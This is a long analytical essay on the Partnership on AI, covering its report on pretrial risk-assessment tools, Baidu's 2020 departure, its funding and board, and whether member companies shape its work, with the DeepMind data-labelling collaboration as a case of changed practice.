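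He was right that a promise of a hearing put little burden on the makers of these tools. The foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, one of the most popular of them, already advised courts to hold a hearing before detaining anyone. The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, responded to the Partnership within four days with its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It agreed with the principles in the report and defended validated risk assessments as a way to reduce racial bias. It also noted that it had published the factors and formula of its own tool, which partly met the demand for openness. It did not address the Partnership's judgement that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on every point.

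Logan Koepke of Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, was a leading critic of the tools. He also welcomed the report, for nearly the opposite reason, saying in the press release that no American jurisdiction he knew of was close to meeting the requirements. The Partnership chose a favourable quotation for its release, but Koepke did oppose risk assessment. A maker of the tools and an opponent could both praise the report because it left open the question they disagreed on.

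The press was no more consistent. Fortune's *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I* (2019) presented the main message as being that AI could be useful in criminal justice but had significant limits. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* (2019), suggested that the companies themselves had taken a stand, which the Partnership had expressly denied in its disclaimer. The Media Lab researchers had worried about non-profits lending the Partnership their reputation. In this case the companies gained some credit too, for criticising products they did not make.

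The comments that non-profits sent to the Judicial Council on their own in late 2018 give a better idea of how much the Partnership had softened the case. Human Rights Watch, which belonged to the Partnership, called the tools "inherently flawed" but also proposed limits on them, such as banning secret tools and counting only convictions as criminal history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another member, asked for separate scores for separate risks, a statement of the tool's confidence, and records that would let a defendant challenge a score. All of these demands reappeared in some form in the Partnership's requirements. Upturn (2018) and six other groups argued that courts should not use the tools before trial at all, but explained how to make them less harmful if courts did use them. So a list of conditions was not necessarily a sign of industry influence, since groups with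 nothing to gain from the technology wrote such lists too.

The non-profits, EFF and Upturn's coalition, took the stricter view that a score should play no part in a decision to detain someone. Upturn's coalition argued that the tools estimate how likely a person is to miss court or be rearrested if nobody helps or supervises them. But before detaining someone, a judge has to decide whether any conditions of release would reduce that risk enough. For instance, a text message reminding people of their court date makes them less likely to miss it, but the tools take no account of reminders. So a judge cannot tell from a high score, even an accurate one, whether conditions of release would be enough.

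The Partnership's consensus did not go that far. Members opposed detaining anyone on a score without a hearing, but they had not agreed to keep the score out of the hearing itself. Ito's phrase about watering down is fair if it refers to that difference, but not as a description of the whole report. In it, the Partnership repeated much of what its civil society members had asked for and told governments that the tools they were buying were not good enough.

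### Did it matter what the companies sold?

Ochigame argued in The Intercept that the Partnership was willing to criticise these tools because none of its major member companies sold them. The technology was too controversial and the market too small, he wrote. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger market for facial recognition.

A company with a product at stake has a reason to contest every damaging sentence in a draft. If staff seek wording that all members can accept, they will tend to drop the sentences the company contests, even if it has no formal veto. Critics face less resistance when no member sells the product. The Partnership's positions would then be weakest on the technologies its members sell, where it most needs to influence them.

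The two cases fit the argument. The Partnership said the pretrial tools were not ready, and its primer on facial recognition, published ten months later, contained no policy recommendations.

Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, gave VentureBeat a different reason for starting with criminal justice. She said questions of bias were most crucial there because the decisions affected people's liberty, and because the government was making them, so transparency was important for public debate. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a first subject, but they do not explain why the Partnership later held back on police use of facial recognition, which is also a government decision and can also deprive people of their liberty.

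Ochigame's explanation does not fit part of his own story. He accused the Partnership of going soft on pretrial tools as well, but by his account the companies had no such tools to sell, so sales cannot explain that. He also had a broader theory, that technology companies favour voluntary principles or modest technical adjustments over bans whatever the product. They might then resist a ban on risk scores because it would set a precedent. This is possible but very hard to test, since almost any position short of a ban would seem to confirm it. It may be simpler to accept Eckersley's explanation that the members disagreed about whether the tools could ever be just. That disagreement would have weakened a joint text even if no companies had taken part.

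The S.B. 10 case shows that the Partnership was willing to criticise legislatures, courts and toolmakers in public. But no major company that funded the Partnership stood to lose sales, so the case cannot show what the staff would have done if one had. The facial recognition case came closer to that situation, but the Partnership's silence does not show why it said nothing. The two cases also differed in date and in how much research the Partnership could draw on, so comparing them is not enough to establish that the companies' interests explain its different responses.

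Drafts with members' comments would be much better evidence. If Amazon or Microsoft had struck out recommendations on facial recognition, the suspicion would be justified. If the staff had never proposed any, the companies' role would be harder to establish. The Partnership has not published any such drafts, and Xiang declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed to the report on pretrial tools. A firm position against a product that a major Partner sold would be strong evidence against Ochigame's theory.

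### What became of S.B. 10

S.B. 10 never took effect. Lagos reported in *Californians Vote No on Replacing Cash Bail, Reject Proposition 25* that the bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. This put the law on hold in January 2019, three months before the Partnership published its report. In November 2020, three weeks after Access Now announced its resignation, about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law.

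According to HuffPost, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California, like the bail industry, opposed the measure, warning of racial bias in the data behind the tools. They made this argument in their own names, without waiting for the Partnership's members to agree. There is no sign that the Partnership's report affected the vote, and many Californians had other reasons to reject the law. The state Republican Party, for example, objected to its cost.

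The result kept cash bail in place without removing the algorithms. Many California counties were already using risk assessment tools, as VentureBeat noted after the vote, and legislators had passed a separate law, S.B. 36, to check them. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, the law required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and requires them to revalidate the tools at least every three years. Agencies must also publish information about the tools, and the Council reports each year on possible bias. These duties are binding, unlike the Partnership's requirements. They resemble its demands for openness and regular audits, although nothing indicates that legislators took them from its report.

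The courts have continued to defend the tools. In August 2025 the Judicial Council of California (2025) opposed a bill to regulate automated decision systems unless legislators amended it, fearing that courts would lose the use of such systems. According to Advancing Pretrial's *California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions* (2026), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 30 April 2026 that courts may detain people before trial only if the state constitution makes them eligible for detention, so a high risk score cannot make anyone else eligible.

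## Why did Baidu leave four months earlier?

When Baidu left in June 2020, it cited financial reasons and, unlike Access Now and the Media Lab researchers, did not object to the Partnership's work. Outside observers suspected that worsening relations between the United States and China mattered more. There is little evidence for either explanation, and the financial one is hard to believe in its simplest form.

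### What each side hoped for

The Partnership on AI announced Baidu's admission in October 2018 in *Introducing Our First Chinese Member to the Partnership on AI*. Terah Lyons said that any discussion of AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation". The Partnership called the admission the beginning of its entrance into China and promised to add more Chinese companies and civil society groups.

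Besides running its search engine, Baidu was developing self-driving cars, a voice assistant and cloud services. Its president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that the effects of AI crossed borders and that the company wanted to share what it knew and learn from its international peers. Baidu's AI specialists would join the working groups, including one on safety-critical AI, which was clearly relevant to its self-driving cars.

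The Partnership had more than 70 members when Baidu joined, according to Dai's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group*. Baidu was the only Chinese company among them and the first member from mainland China. It was not the first Chinese member overall, because the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had already joined, as the marketing information service WARC pointed out.

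The expansion into China did not get much further. The Partnership on AI brought members together in Beijing and other cities in 2019, but Baidu was the only Chinese company on its list of Partners for that year. Its annual report mentions Baidu only in that list, so it is hard to tell whether Baidu's researchers contributed much.

### The departure

Will Knight reported in Wired on 18 June 2020 that Baidu had left. In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and that it "hopes to be able to resume membership in 2021". According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary of the Wired story by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Baidu also blamed the high cost of membership.

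Baidu's quoted statement does not mention money, so the public learned of the weaker outlook from Lyons. She had some reason to prefer this explanation, since losing a member that is short of cash reflects better on the Partnership than losing one that is no longer interested. But Baidu could easily have contradicted her, so she probably reported its reason accurately. The talk of renewing suggests that Baidu let its membership lapse rather than resigning in protest.

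### Could Baidu afford the dues?

The Partnership does not publish what each company pays, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. It projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019 and named 23 for-profit Partners. If those companies had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have contributed about $350,000. Wired estimated the dues at a few hundred thousand dollars, according to DeepLearning.AI. Dues of $350,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion.

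The true figure was probably lower. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that actual revenue in 2019 was $6.14 million, which reduces the estimate to about $267,000 per company. Companies did not pay all of that, because the Partnership also had philanthropic funders. The split for 2019 is not public, but the Partnership on AI says companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The same share in 2019 would have meant about $142,000 per company.

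The members also probably didn't pay equal shares. The founding companies and Apple first funded the Partnership through multi-year grants, so Baidu, which joined later, may have paid less. Non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so a single year's revenue may not match what members paid that year.

These uncertainties hardly affect whether Baidu could afford to stay, because the Partnership's entire 2019 revenue was about 0.04 per cent of Baidu's.

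Baidu was having a bad year, however. Han (2020), in *Baidu First-Quarter Revenue Drops 7%, Offset by iQiyi Growth*, reported that income from online marketing, which made up most of Baidu's revenue, fell 19 per cent in the first quarter as the pandemic spread. Net income for the quarter was only $6 million, according to Pandaily's *Baidu to Buy Back Up to $1 Billion Shares* (2020). A year's dues of $350,000 would have been about 6 per cent of that.

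But Baidu was not short of cash. In its first-quarter results, Baidu (2020) reported $20.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it planned to spend up to $1 billion buying back its own shares. It expected second-quarter revenue to be between 5 per cent lower and 4 per cent higher than a year earlier, though it warned that the pandemic made forecasting difficult. Robin Li, the chief executive, said in the announcement that business activity in China was recovering and that the company stood to benefit, though chief executives tend to be optimistic when they address investors.

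In a bad year, a manager at a large company who has to cut a department's budget may drop a $350,000 membership even if the company has plenty of cash. The financial explanation is believable in this form, but it means that Baidu could afford the dues and decided membership was not worth them. The size of the dues does not explain why Baidu valued membership so little. Perhaps the working groups had produced nothing its engineers could use, or belonging to an American-led organisation had become awkward.

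Other companies dropped off the membership list at about the same time. Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce were on the 2019 list but not on the one the Partnership on AI published in February 2021. Larger companies bought Cogitai and Element AI, both start-ups, at around that time, which may explain their absence. The reasons for the other four are not public. None of the six was Chinese, so companies could evidently leave in this period for reasons unrelated to tensions between the United States and China. That makes it more plausible that Baidu made an ordinary commercial decision.

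### Relations between the United States and China

Observers who doubted the financial explanation pointed to politics. IndiaAI reported that in October 2019 the US government had added six Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, citing their involvement in human rights abuses. American firms need a government licence to supply restricted goods and technology to listed companies. The US government had also tightened restrictions on advanced chips for Huawei, the telecoms company. In June 2020, the month Baidu left, IndiaAI noted that the United States had joined the Global Partnership on AI, a separate organisation of governments, partly to counter China.

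A Chinese company could reasonably have felt less welcome in an American-led forum by then, or seen less point in belonging to one. People also look for another reason because the dues were so small. But the political explanation is an inference from the timing and circumstances. Neither Baidu nor Lyons has publicly given politics as a reason, and there is no public evidence that either government asked Baidu to leave.

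The two accounts also attribute different claims to unnamed experts. IndiaAI reported only that experts had noted the growing tension around the decision, while DeepLearning.AI wrote that experts believed the tension played a bigger part in the departure than money. Both accounts probably rely on Wired's reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

However, the trade restrictions applied to other Chinese companies and did not forbid Baidu from taking part in a working group on fairness. The US and China were also already in a trade dispute when Baidu joined, as WARC noted at the time, so bad relations alone had not kept it away. Relations could have worsened enough to change its mind, given how much had happened since.

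Baidu was still willing to join American organisations. On 30 June 2020, 12 days after the Wired story, Open Invention Network (2020) announced that Baidu had joined. The network is based in North Carolina, and its members agree not to use certain patents against one another's open-source software. Joining is free and brings legal protection, whereas the Partnership charged its corporate members and offered them discussion and guidance. Baidu's two decisions that month are easier to explain as a comparison of costs and benefits than as a political decision to avoid American groups, although a patent agreement is less sensitive than a forum on the ethics of AI.

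Baidu did not return in 2021. Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021) reports that in June of that year it brought together 36 Chinese technology companies to develop AI applications jointly, with its own chief technology officer as chairman. The alliance was commercial and no substitute for an ethics forum, but it shows that Baidu was willing to take part in industry bodies it found useful. Its revenue was growing again that year, so a temporary shortage of money does not explain why it stayed away.

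Most likely, Baidu no longer thought membership was worth its modest price, and the pandemic gave it an occasion to stop paying. Politics may well have made membership less valuable, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Leaving at no cost

The Partnership on AI's published terms include no penalty for leaving. Baidu gave up its place in the Partnership's meetings and working groups, but it saved its annual contribution and could still read the Partnership's guidance, which is mostly public. Leaving also need not end cooperation. In 2025 a Salesforce executive praised her company's work on one of the Partnership's steering committees, although Salesforce was not on that year's list of Partners.

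Members can leave easily, which limits what the Partnership can ask of them. If it asked a company to give up a product that earned $5 million a year, the company would compare that loss with what it would lose by leaving, namely the benefits of membership and perhaps some of its reputation. A company that would not pay even $350,000 a year to belong would leave rather than give up the product. Baidu seems to have been in roughly this position in 2020, even though the Partnership had not asked it to give up anything. If Baidu left because of politics instead, the Partnership's influence was no stronger, since it lost a member to events outside its control.

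Leaving is harder for some companies than for others. If Google or Microsoft left the organisation it helped to found, journalists would ask what it was trying to avoid, and the company might prefer to accept a mildly inconvenient guideline. One argument for letting members leave freely is that companies join more readily when they know they can get out. Baidu might never have joined a body that could punish it for leaving. But if members can leave freely, the Partnership has to keep its demands low or make membership valuable enough that companies will accept higher ones.

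We can learn little about Access Now's complaint from Baidu's exit, since Baidu endorsed the Partnership's mission and talked of coming back. Baidu may still have been dissatisfied, because a company that wants to be able to return has no reason to complain in public. When Access Now left, the Partnership lost one of the groups that hoped to influence its member companies, whereas Baidu was one of the companies those groups might have influenced.

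### A Partnership without Chinese developers

The Partnership on AI's list of Partners for 2025 includes no Chinese companies, large or small. None of the five organisations it welcomed in April 2026, which include the law firm DLA Piper and the benchmarking group MLCommons, is a Chinese company.

The Partnership has some members with Chinese connections. The 2025 list includes the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy and the AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, joined that year. *Partnership on AI Welcomes 10 New Partners* says that Concordia researches AI safety and advises leading AI companies and policymakers. Concordia could therefore pass ideas between the Partnership and Chinese developers, but it cannot commit those developers to anything.

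The absence of Chinese developers matters more for norms that require restraint, such as delaying the release of a dangerous model until it passes certain tests, than for norms on documentation or labelling. A guideline on documenting a model can help that model's users even if no other developer follows it. Labels on AI-generated images can also help when only some companies use them, although unlabelled images from other companies would still circulate. Restraint is much harder to sustain when only some competitors practise it, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies can also cite their Chinese rivals as a reason not to wait. If the danger is serious enough, a single developer outside the agreement may be able to cause the harm.

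Keeping Baidu would not have solved this problem. Baidu was only one of several large Chinese developers, and the Partnership had not recruited any of the others. Baidu had also promised no more than the other members, so staying would not have obliged it to delay a release. But at least one Chinese developer would have taken part when the Partnership discussed such a norm, and Baidu's engineers could have said which parts a Chinese company might accept.

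## Do the companies that pay for the Partnership control it?

Companies probably supply most of the Partnership's money, and under its bylaws they hold as many board seats as non-profits do. Neither fact proves that they control it, and there is no documented case of a company stopping the Partnership from publishing something. Critics have a stronger case that companies influence it in less visible ways, such as by affecting which subjects it takes up and how carefully its staff write about a donor's business.

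### The money

Multi-year grants from the founding companies and Apple gave the Partnership a large early surplus. According to tax filings collected by ProPublica, it took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 together and spent less than $4 million. It then ran deficits in each of the next five years, totaling $7.3 million, before returning to surplus in 2024.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
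|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

The deficits don't necessarily mean that donors were losing interest. If the Partnership recorded the early grants when donors promised them, it may have been spending that money as planned. Still, its net assets would have covered about 17 months of spending at the end of 2020, but about 10 months at the end of 2023.

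The Partnership on AI reported that 53 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy. Its 2024 figures are less certain. It reported 80 per cent from companies, 14 per cent from philanthropy and 6 per cent from other sources, but it printed the same three percentages for its expenses, so one set may be a copying error. The tax return gives the revenue figures some support, since about 7 per cent of that year's revenue came from rent, investments and other sources besides donations. If the figures for both years are right, the companies' share fell by 27 percentage points in a year, which a few large grants could cause in a budget of this size.

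Schedule A of the tax return gives a rough guide to a longer period, because a charity has to show there that it does not depend too heavily on a few large donors. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, and $35.0 million in total support, which also includes items such as rent and interest. The threshold for a large donor is 2 per cent of total support, or about $700,900 over the five years. The charity adds up only what each donor gave above that threshold, so a donor of $1 million would add about $299,100 to the sum.

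For the Partnership this sum was $15.0 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions. The large donors' full share must be higher, because this sum excludes the first $700,900 each of them gave. The return does not list the number of large donors. If there were six, one for each company seat on the original board, they gave $19.2 million in total, or 58 per cent of contributions, and if there were ten, they gave 66 per cent.

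Not all the large donors were companies. Schedule A counts private foundations in the same way, and the MacArthur Foundation awarded the Partnership $800,000 in 2020, enough by itself to put the foundation over the threshold. An earlier version of the Partnership's governance page also lists Luminate, Pivotal Ventures and the Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations as funders. More recently, the Partnership announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies launched in October 2025. The filings show that a small group of donors supplied about half the money or more. Most of those donors were probably companies, but the filings alone cannot establish that.

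### The board

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. According to the Partnership on AI, the first board had six non-profit directors and six company seats, one of which Google and DeepMind shared. The founding companies' representatives serve limited terms, as the Partnership explained in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* in 2018.

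The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page has the most recent full list of directors and their employers, which appears to date from the first half of 2025. The list has 18 directors, nine from companies and nine from elsewhere. Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft each had an employee on the board. The other nine included people from the ACLU, the BBC, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria and the University of Washington's law school.

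The board has changed since then. In August 2025 the Partnership on AI added Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab, Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor, as other directors' terms ended. An employee of a large technology company chaired the board for most of the Partnership's history. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair until October 2023, when Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him (Partnership on AI, 2023). In 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC replaced Holland. The new vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One, who previously sat on the board for Amazon.

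With equal numbers, the company directors cannot outvote the non-profit directors, but either group can block a proposal that needs a majority. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the year Access Now left, lists ten voting directors. If they were split five and five, either side could have stopped a new strategy by voting together. The 2024 return lists 19, and the extra vote probably belongs to the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay. If so, she would have the deciding vote whenever all the company directors opposed all the non-profit directors.

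The 2024 return also lists 17 of the 19 directors as independent. At least eight of the 19 worked for companies, so most of those eight must have counted as independent. Independence on the tax form depends mainly on whether directors receive pay from the charity or do business with it, so a director can qualify while working for one of its largest donors.

The board's equal split between companies and non-profits also does not guarantee civil society groups as many seats as companies. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was among the directors who joined in January 2017. OpenAI described itself as a non-profit, so Amodei presumably held one of the six non-profit seats, though his employer was developing AI. By 2020 the Partnership listed OpenAI as an industry member.

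The Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page lists the board as it stood a few months after Access Now left. Only two directors came from advocacy groups: Carol Rose of the ACLU and Angela Glover Blackwell of PolicyLink, which campaigns for racial and economic equity. The other non-company directors were two academics, a foundation officer and Finlay, then the Partnership's acting head. The board could therefore satisfy the bylaws and still give groups like Access Now only a small part in running the organisation.

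### What the board and donors may decide

The board approves the research programme and every new Partner, and it sets the chief executive's pay. The Partnership says it keeps directors out of individual projects to stop them from dictating findings that suit the founding companies' profits.

The rule against tying companies' gifts to projects serves the same purpose. Foundations are freer to fund particular projects. According to the Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* page, some funders support specific projects with agreed outputs. In 2019, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $25,000 for a meeting at which low-wage workers could comment on the Partnership's ideas about AI and work.

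The rule covers only "primary" corporate funding, which leaves room for exceptions. DeepMind paid for a fellowship on diversity and inclusion, which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced at the Partnership's 2019 meeting in London. The Partnership hired the fellow in July 2020 to study why women and members of minorities leave AI teams. DeepMind therefore paid for work on a specific subject, though one that could easily have embarrassed the company.

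The Partnership on AI has disclosed a possible conflict of interest in at least one case. Its *Funding Disclosure* for a study it had funded noted that Apple was a donor and had an employee on the board when the study came out. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, but it lets readers judge the work with that in mind, which is better than leaving them to find the connection in a tax return.

### Could companies veto a publication?

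Lyons denied that companies had a veto, which matches the Partnership's written policy that Partners may "never individually dictate" its decisions. But that wording only rules out control by a single Partner, so several companies might still block a decision by objecting together. Staff who wanted consensus might also treat one strong objection as final.

If the companies that fund the Partnership had a general veto over what it publishes, they would probably have blocked some of its criticism. In 2020 it found that most tools for explaining AI decisions helped engineers fix their models but did little for the people those decisions affected. In 2025 it reported that companies' transparency efforts largely left out the effects on workers. Its 2026 review of how companies document their models' effects was also unflattering.

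But all of these publications criticise practices common across the industry. None recommends that a named member withdraw a profitable product, and a company would have most reason to veto a publication that did. The Partnership has rarely taken on such a difficult case, so the lack of any known veto is only moderately reassuring. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a veto without seeing the drafts.

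The board also decides admissions, so company directors could vote to keep hostile groups out, but there is no sign that they have. The board admitted Access Now a few weeks after the group publicly complained of industry's influence in Brussels. The AI Now Institute, another frequent critic of the large technology companies, has been a Partner for years.

### Do companies choose the subjects?

A company without a veto could still block a report by keeping the Partnership from starting it. Company directors have a more direct say in what the Partnership works on, because the board approves the research programme. The facial recognition primer best fits the suspicion that companies use this influence. The Partnership ruled policy recommendations out of the primer's scope, so Amazon and Microsoft had none to oppose.

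Academic research suggests that this kind of influence is common. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, more than any other method, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research, for instance through funding. The study supports examining which subjects the Partnership takes up before looking for vetoes. But it collected experts' opinions about government policy and did not measure companies' influence, so it can't show that company directors steered the Partnership's board.

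The Partnership's choice of subjects does not suggest that its members keep it away from their businesses, or that its board wants to protect them from all scrutiny. It has worked for years on the conditions of the people who label training data, whose labour AI developers buy. It has also worked on AI-generated media, on automation and jobs, and on the safety of the large models that several Partners sell.

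How the Partnership defines its questions may matter more. Its work on data labelling includes guidance for companies on dealing with suppliers and a template for disclosing how they treat workers. A company can use this guidance and keep buying the same service. Much of the Partnership's other work also helps companies do something more responsibly. That is natural for an organisation devoted to best practices, but it also suits the companies, because the Partnership rarely questions whether they should stop doing it.

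This does not prove that the companies imposed the approach. The founders chose best practices as the Partnership's purpose in 2016, and many non-profits joined knowing this. Foundations also influence the choice, because they can pay for specific projects. Showing that company directors were responsible would require minutes in which they opposed a proposal, or a record of the board refusing a subject that staff and non-profits wanted, and neither is public.

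### Do staff hold back?

Because the Partnership's staff know who pays them, they might soften a recommendation that would cost a large donor money, or never propose it, without being told to. This would leave very little evidence, since they might not be aware of doing it.

The accounts show why staff might worry about losing a large donor. If the six hypothetical large donors gave equal amounts, each gave about $640,000 a year. The Partnership employed 28 people in 2024, down from 38 in 2020, and spent about $208,000 per employee on pay and benefits. Losing one such donor would therefore have removed the funding for about three jobs. Baidu had already shown that a company could stop paying with little consequence for itself. Half the directors who set the chief executive's pay also come from companies.

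In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied a similar problem in universities, comparing the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities, more than half had taken money from large technology companies at some point. They argued that such funding can influence the questions researchers ask, even when the funders don't try to dictate the answers.

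The Partnership's staff have more to fear from losing a donor than a tenured professor does, because the professor keeps a salary if a company withdraws a grant, while they might lose their jobs. But the Partnership's money comes from foundations that often want it to be critical and from several companies that compete with one another, so a recommendation that offends Amazon won't necessarily offend Google. A recommendation that threatened the whole industry would be riskier, because several donors might object at once.

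Fear of losing money is also a poor explanation for the case that troubled Access Now most. When the Partnership published its facial recognition primer in February 2020, it had enough net assets to cover about 18 months of spending. It was nearly as well funded then as in April 2019, when it took a much firmer line on pretrial tools, so a shortage of money does not explain the difference. Staff may still have been thinking about whether the founders would renew their grants, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that they were.

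If company funding makes the Partnership cautious, it should become bolder as foundations pay for more of its work. The 2026 review of companies' documentation fits that prediction, since it came out after the year in which philanthropy's share of its funding reached 47 per cent, but one report is too little to confirm it. In 2025 the Partnership also set up the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside experts meant to keep its work independent and rigorous. The council could help staff who want to resist a donor, especially if it publishes its advice and any disagreements.

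### Who has the time to take part?

Companies can also gain influence by taking part more than other members can. Microsoft can send a researcher to every meeting on a subject, have a lawyer read the draft and return detailed comments within the week. A human rights group with three people working on technology may have to choose between commenting on that draft and working on a bill in parliament. Even if the Partnership gives equal weight to every comment, the organisation that sends the most will have the most effect on the text.

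Non-profits outnumbered companies by about three to one in 2020, so the companies would have had to participate far more per member to dominate a discussion. They probably had the resources to do so, but it is unclear whether they did. Attendance lists, or a count of comments by type of organisation, would help settle this without revealing what anyone said.

Paying non-profits for their time would reduce the imbalance. The Partnership paid $127,500 in grants in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020. The 2020 total was under 3 per cent of that year's spending and, split equally, would have come to about $4,300 for each non-profit Partner. Grantable, a directory of grant-makers, lists eight grants in 2020, one in 2021 and none from 2022 to 2024. It does not name the recipients, and the totals do not show whether any of the money paid for non-profits to take part.

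Even if all of it did, the amounts were too small to make up for the difference in resources, and the grants soon stopped. The Partnership may have helped in other ways, such as paying travel costs or having its own staff consult affected groups. But a non-profit could not have relied on these grants for long to pay for an employee's time.

This kind of influence fits Access Now's complaint most closely. Civil society's role could have shrunk without anyone intending it, as projects multiplied and small groups could not keep up. The evidence for this is also thin, consisting mainly of an obvious difference in resources and one member's account.

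### Lending the companies a good name

Non-profits may help companies just by belonging to the same organisation. An Amazon executive can tell a legislator that the company works on responsible AI alongside the ACLU and UNICEF, and this will be true whatever the Partnership publishes. The Media Lab researchers complained about this, among other things, and Lyons was referring to it when she spoke of a "fig leaf for industry".

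Safeguards against company control do not answer this objection and might even strengthen it. Membership would do little for the companies' reputations if everyone knew they dictated the Partnership's reports, and it helps them more when the organisation is respected and independent. A non-profit could therefore be satisfied that nobody had interfered with a report and still worry about how the companies were using its name.

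The Partnership gives companies a place to present themselves well. Its 2024 annual report quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that responsible use of AI is "core to OpenAI's mission" and that the Synthetic Media Framework had been useful. In the 2020 report, a senior public policy manager at Amazon praises the Partnership for bringing industry, civil society and academia together. Both may have been sincere, and non-profits appear in the same reports. These quotations are not evidence that companies used their membership to put off regulation. Better evidence would be a company citing its membership as a reason not to pass a law, or an official accepting that argument, but Access Now's letter mentions no such case.

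A non-profit can limit the damage by continuing to criticise the companies in public. The ACLU has had someone on the Partnership's board for most of the Partnership's history and has still campaigned against facial recognition. This suggests that membership does not silence a non-profit, at least not a large one with its own lawyers and press office. A small group's objections are less likely to be heard, so people may know only that it is a member.

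## Has the Partnership changed what its member companies do?

Access Now said it had seen no change in the member companies, while Lyons said some had begun to make different choices. To test any example, it helps to ask whether the company said it would follow one of the Partnership's recommendations, whether its practice then changed, and whether it would have changed anyway.

A company's endorsement of the Partnership's guidance is easy to check but is weak evidence of influence, because the company may already do what the guidance describes. A change in practice is better evidence, but companies also respond to laws, customers, rivals and bad publicity. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the Partnership, so judging its influence requires indirect evidence, such as whether the company changed its practice before the guidance appeared, what reasons it gave, and whether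 similar companies outside the Partnership made the same change.

The Partnership on AI mostly counts things other than changes in what its member companies do. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the figures on changes in practice cover areas of focus, new resources, downloads (more than 6,600) and supporters or endorsers (more than 40). A company can download a guideline without following it. The Partnership's *Impact Stories* page has seven entries, the latest from December 2023, and only one title, about researchers at Meta, mentions a company applying the Partnership's guidance.

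### The examples from 2020

Lyons's most specific example was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises manipulated video. The Partnership on AI dates the start of its media integrity work to this contest, in which it worked with the BBC and WITNESS. Facebook and Microsoft took part, but that is different from following a recommendation, and Lyons did not tell VentureBeat that either company had changed a product as a result. Both also had their own reasons to want better detection, since fake videos can embarrass any company that hosts them. The contest may have produced good research, but it is not evidence that the Partnership changed the companies' behaviour.

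Her other example, fairness work with companies she declined to name, may be a real case of influence, but outsiders cannot apply the three questions to it.

### Data workers at DeepMind

The best documented case came two years later and concerned the people who prepare data for AI systems. They label images, clean data and check what models produce, often through crowdsourcing platforms and for low pay. The Partnership calls this work data enrichment, and in 2021 it published a white paper on how AI developers could improve the workers' conditions. DeepMind then spent about a year working with the Partnership's staff to put the recommendations into practice.

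DeepMind clearly said it would follow the guidance. Paterson and Hawkins (2022), in *Best practices for data enrichment*, set out five steps for the company's researchers:

- choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker above the local living wage;
- run a pilot before starting a project;
- find workers suited to the task;
- give them instructions that someone has checked;
- set up regular ways for them to communicate with the researchers.

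DeepMind also changed its practice. In *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*, Jindal lists a two-page guideline, a revised ethics review, a checklist for good instructions, a table comparing suppliers and a spreadsheet of living wages in places where data enrichment workers often live. The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* adds that DeepMind would use suppliers only in regions where workers receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers. DeepMind tried the new process on a few projects before extending it to the whole company.

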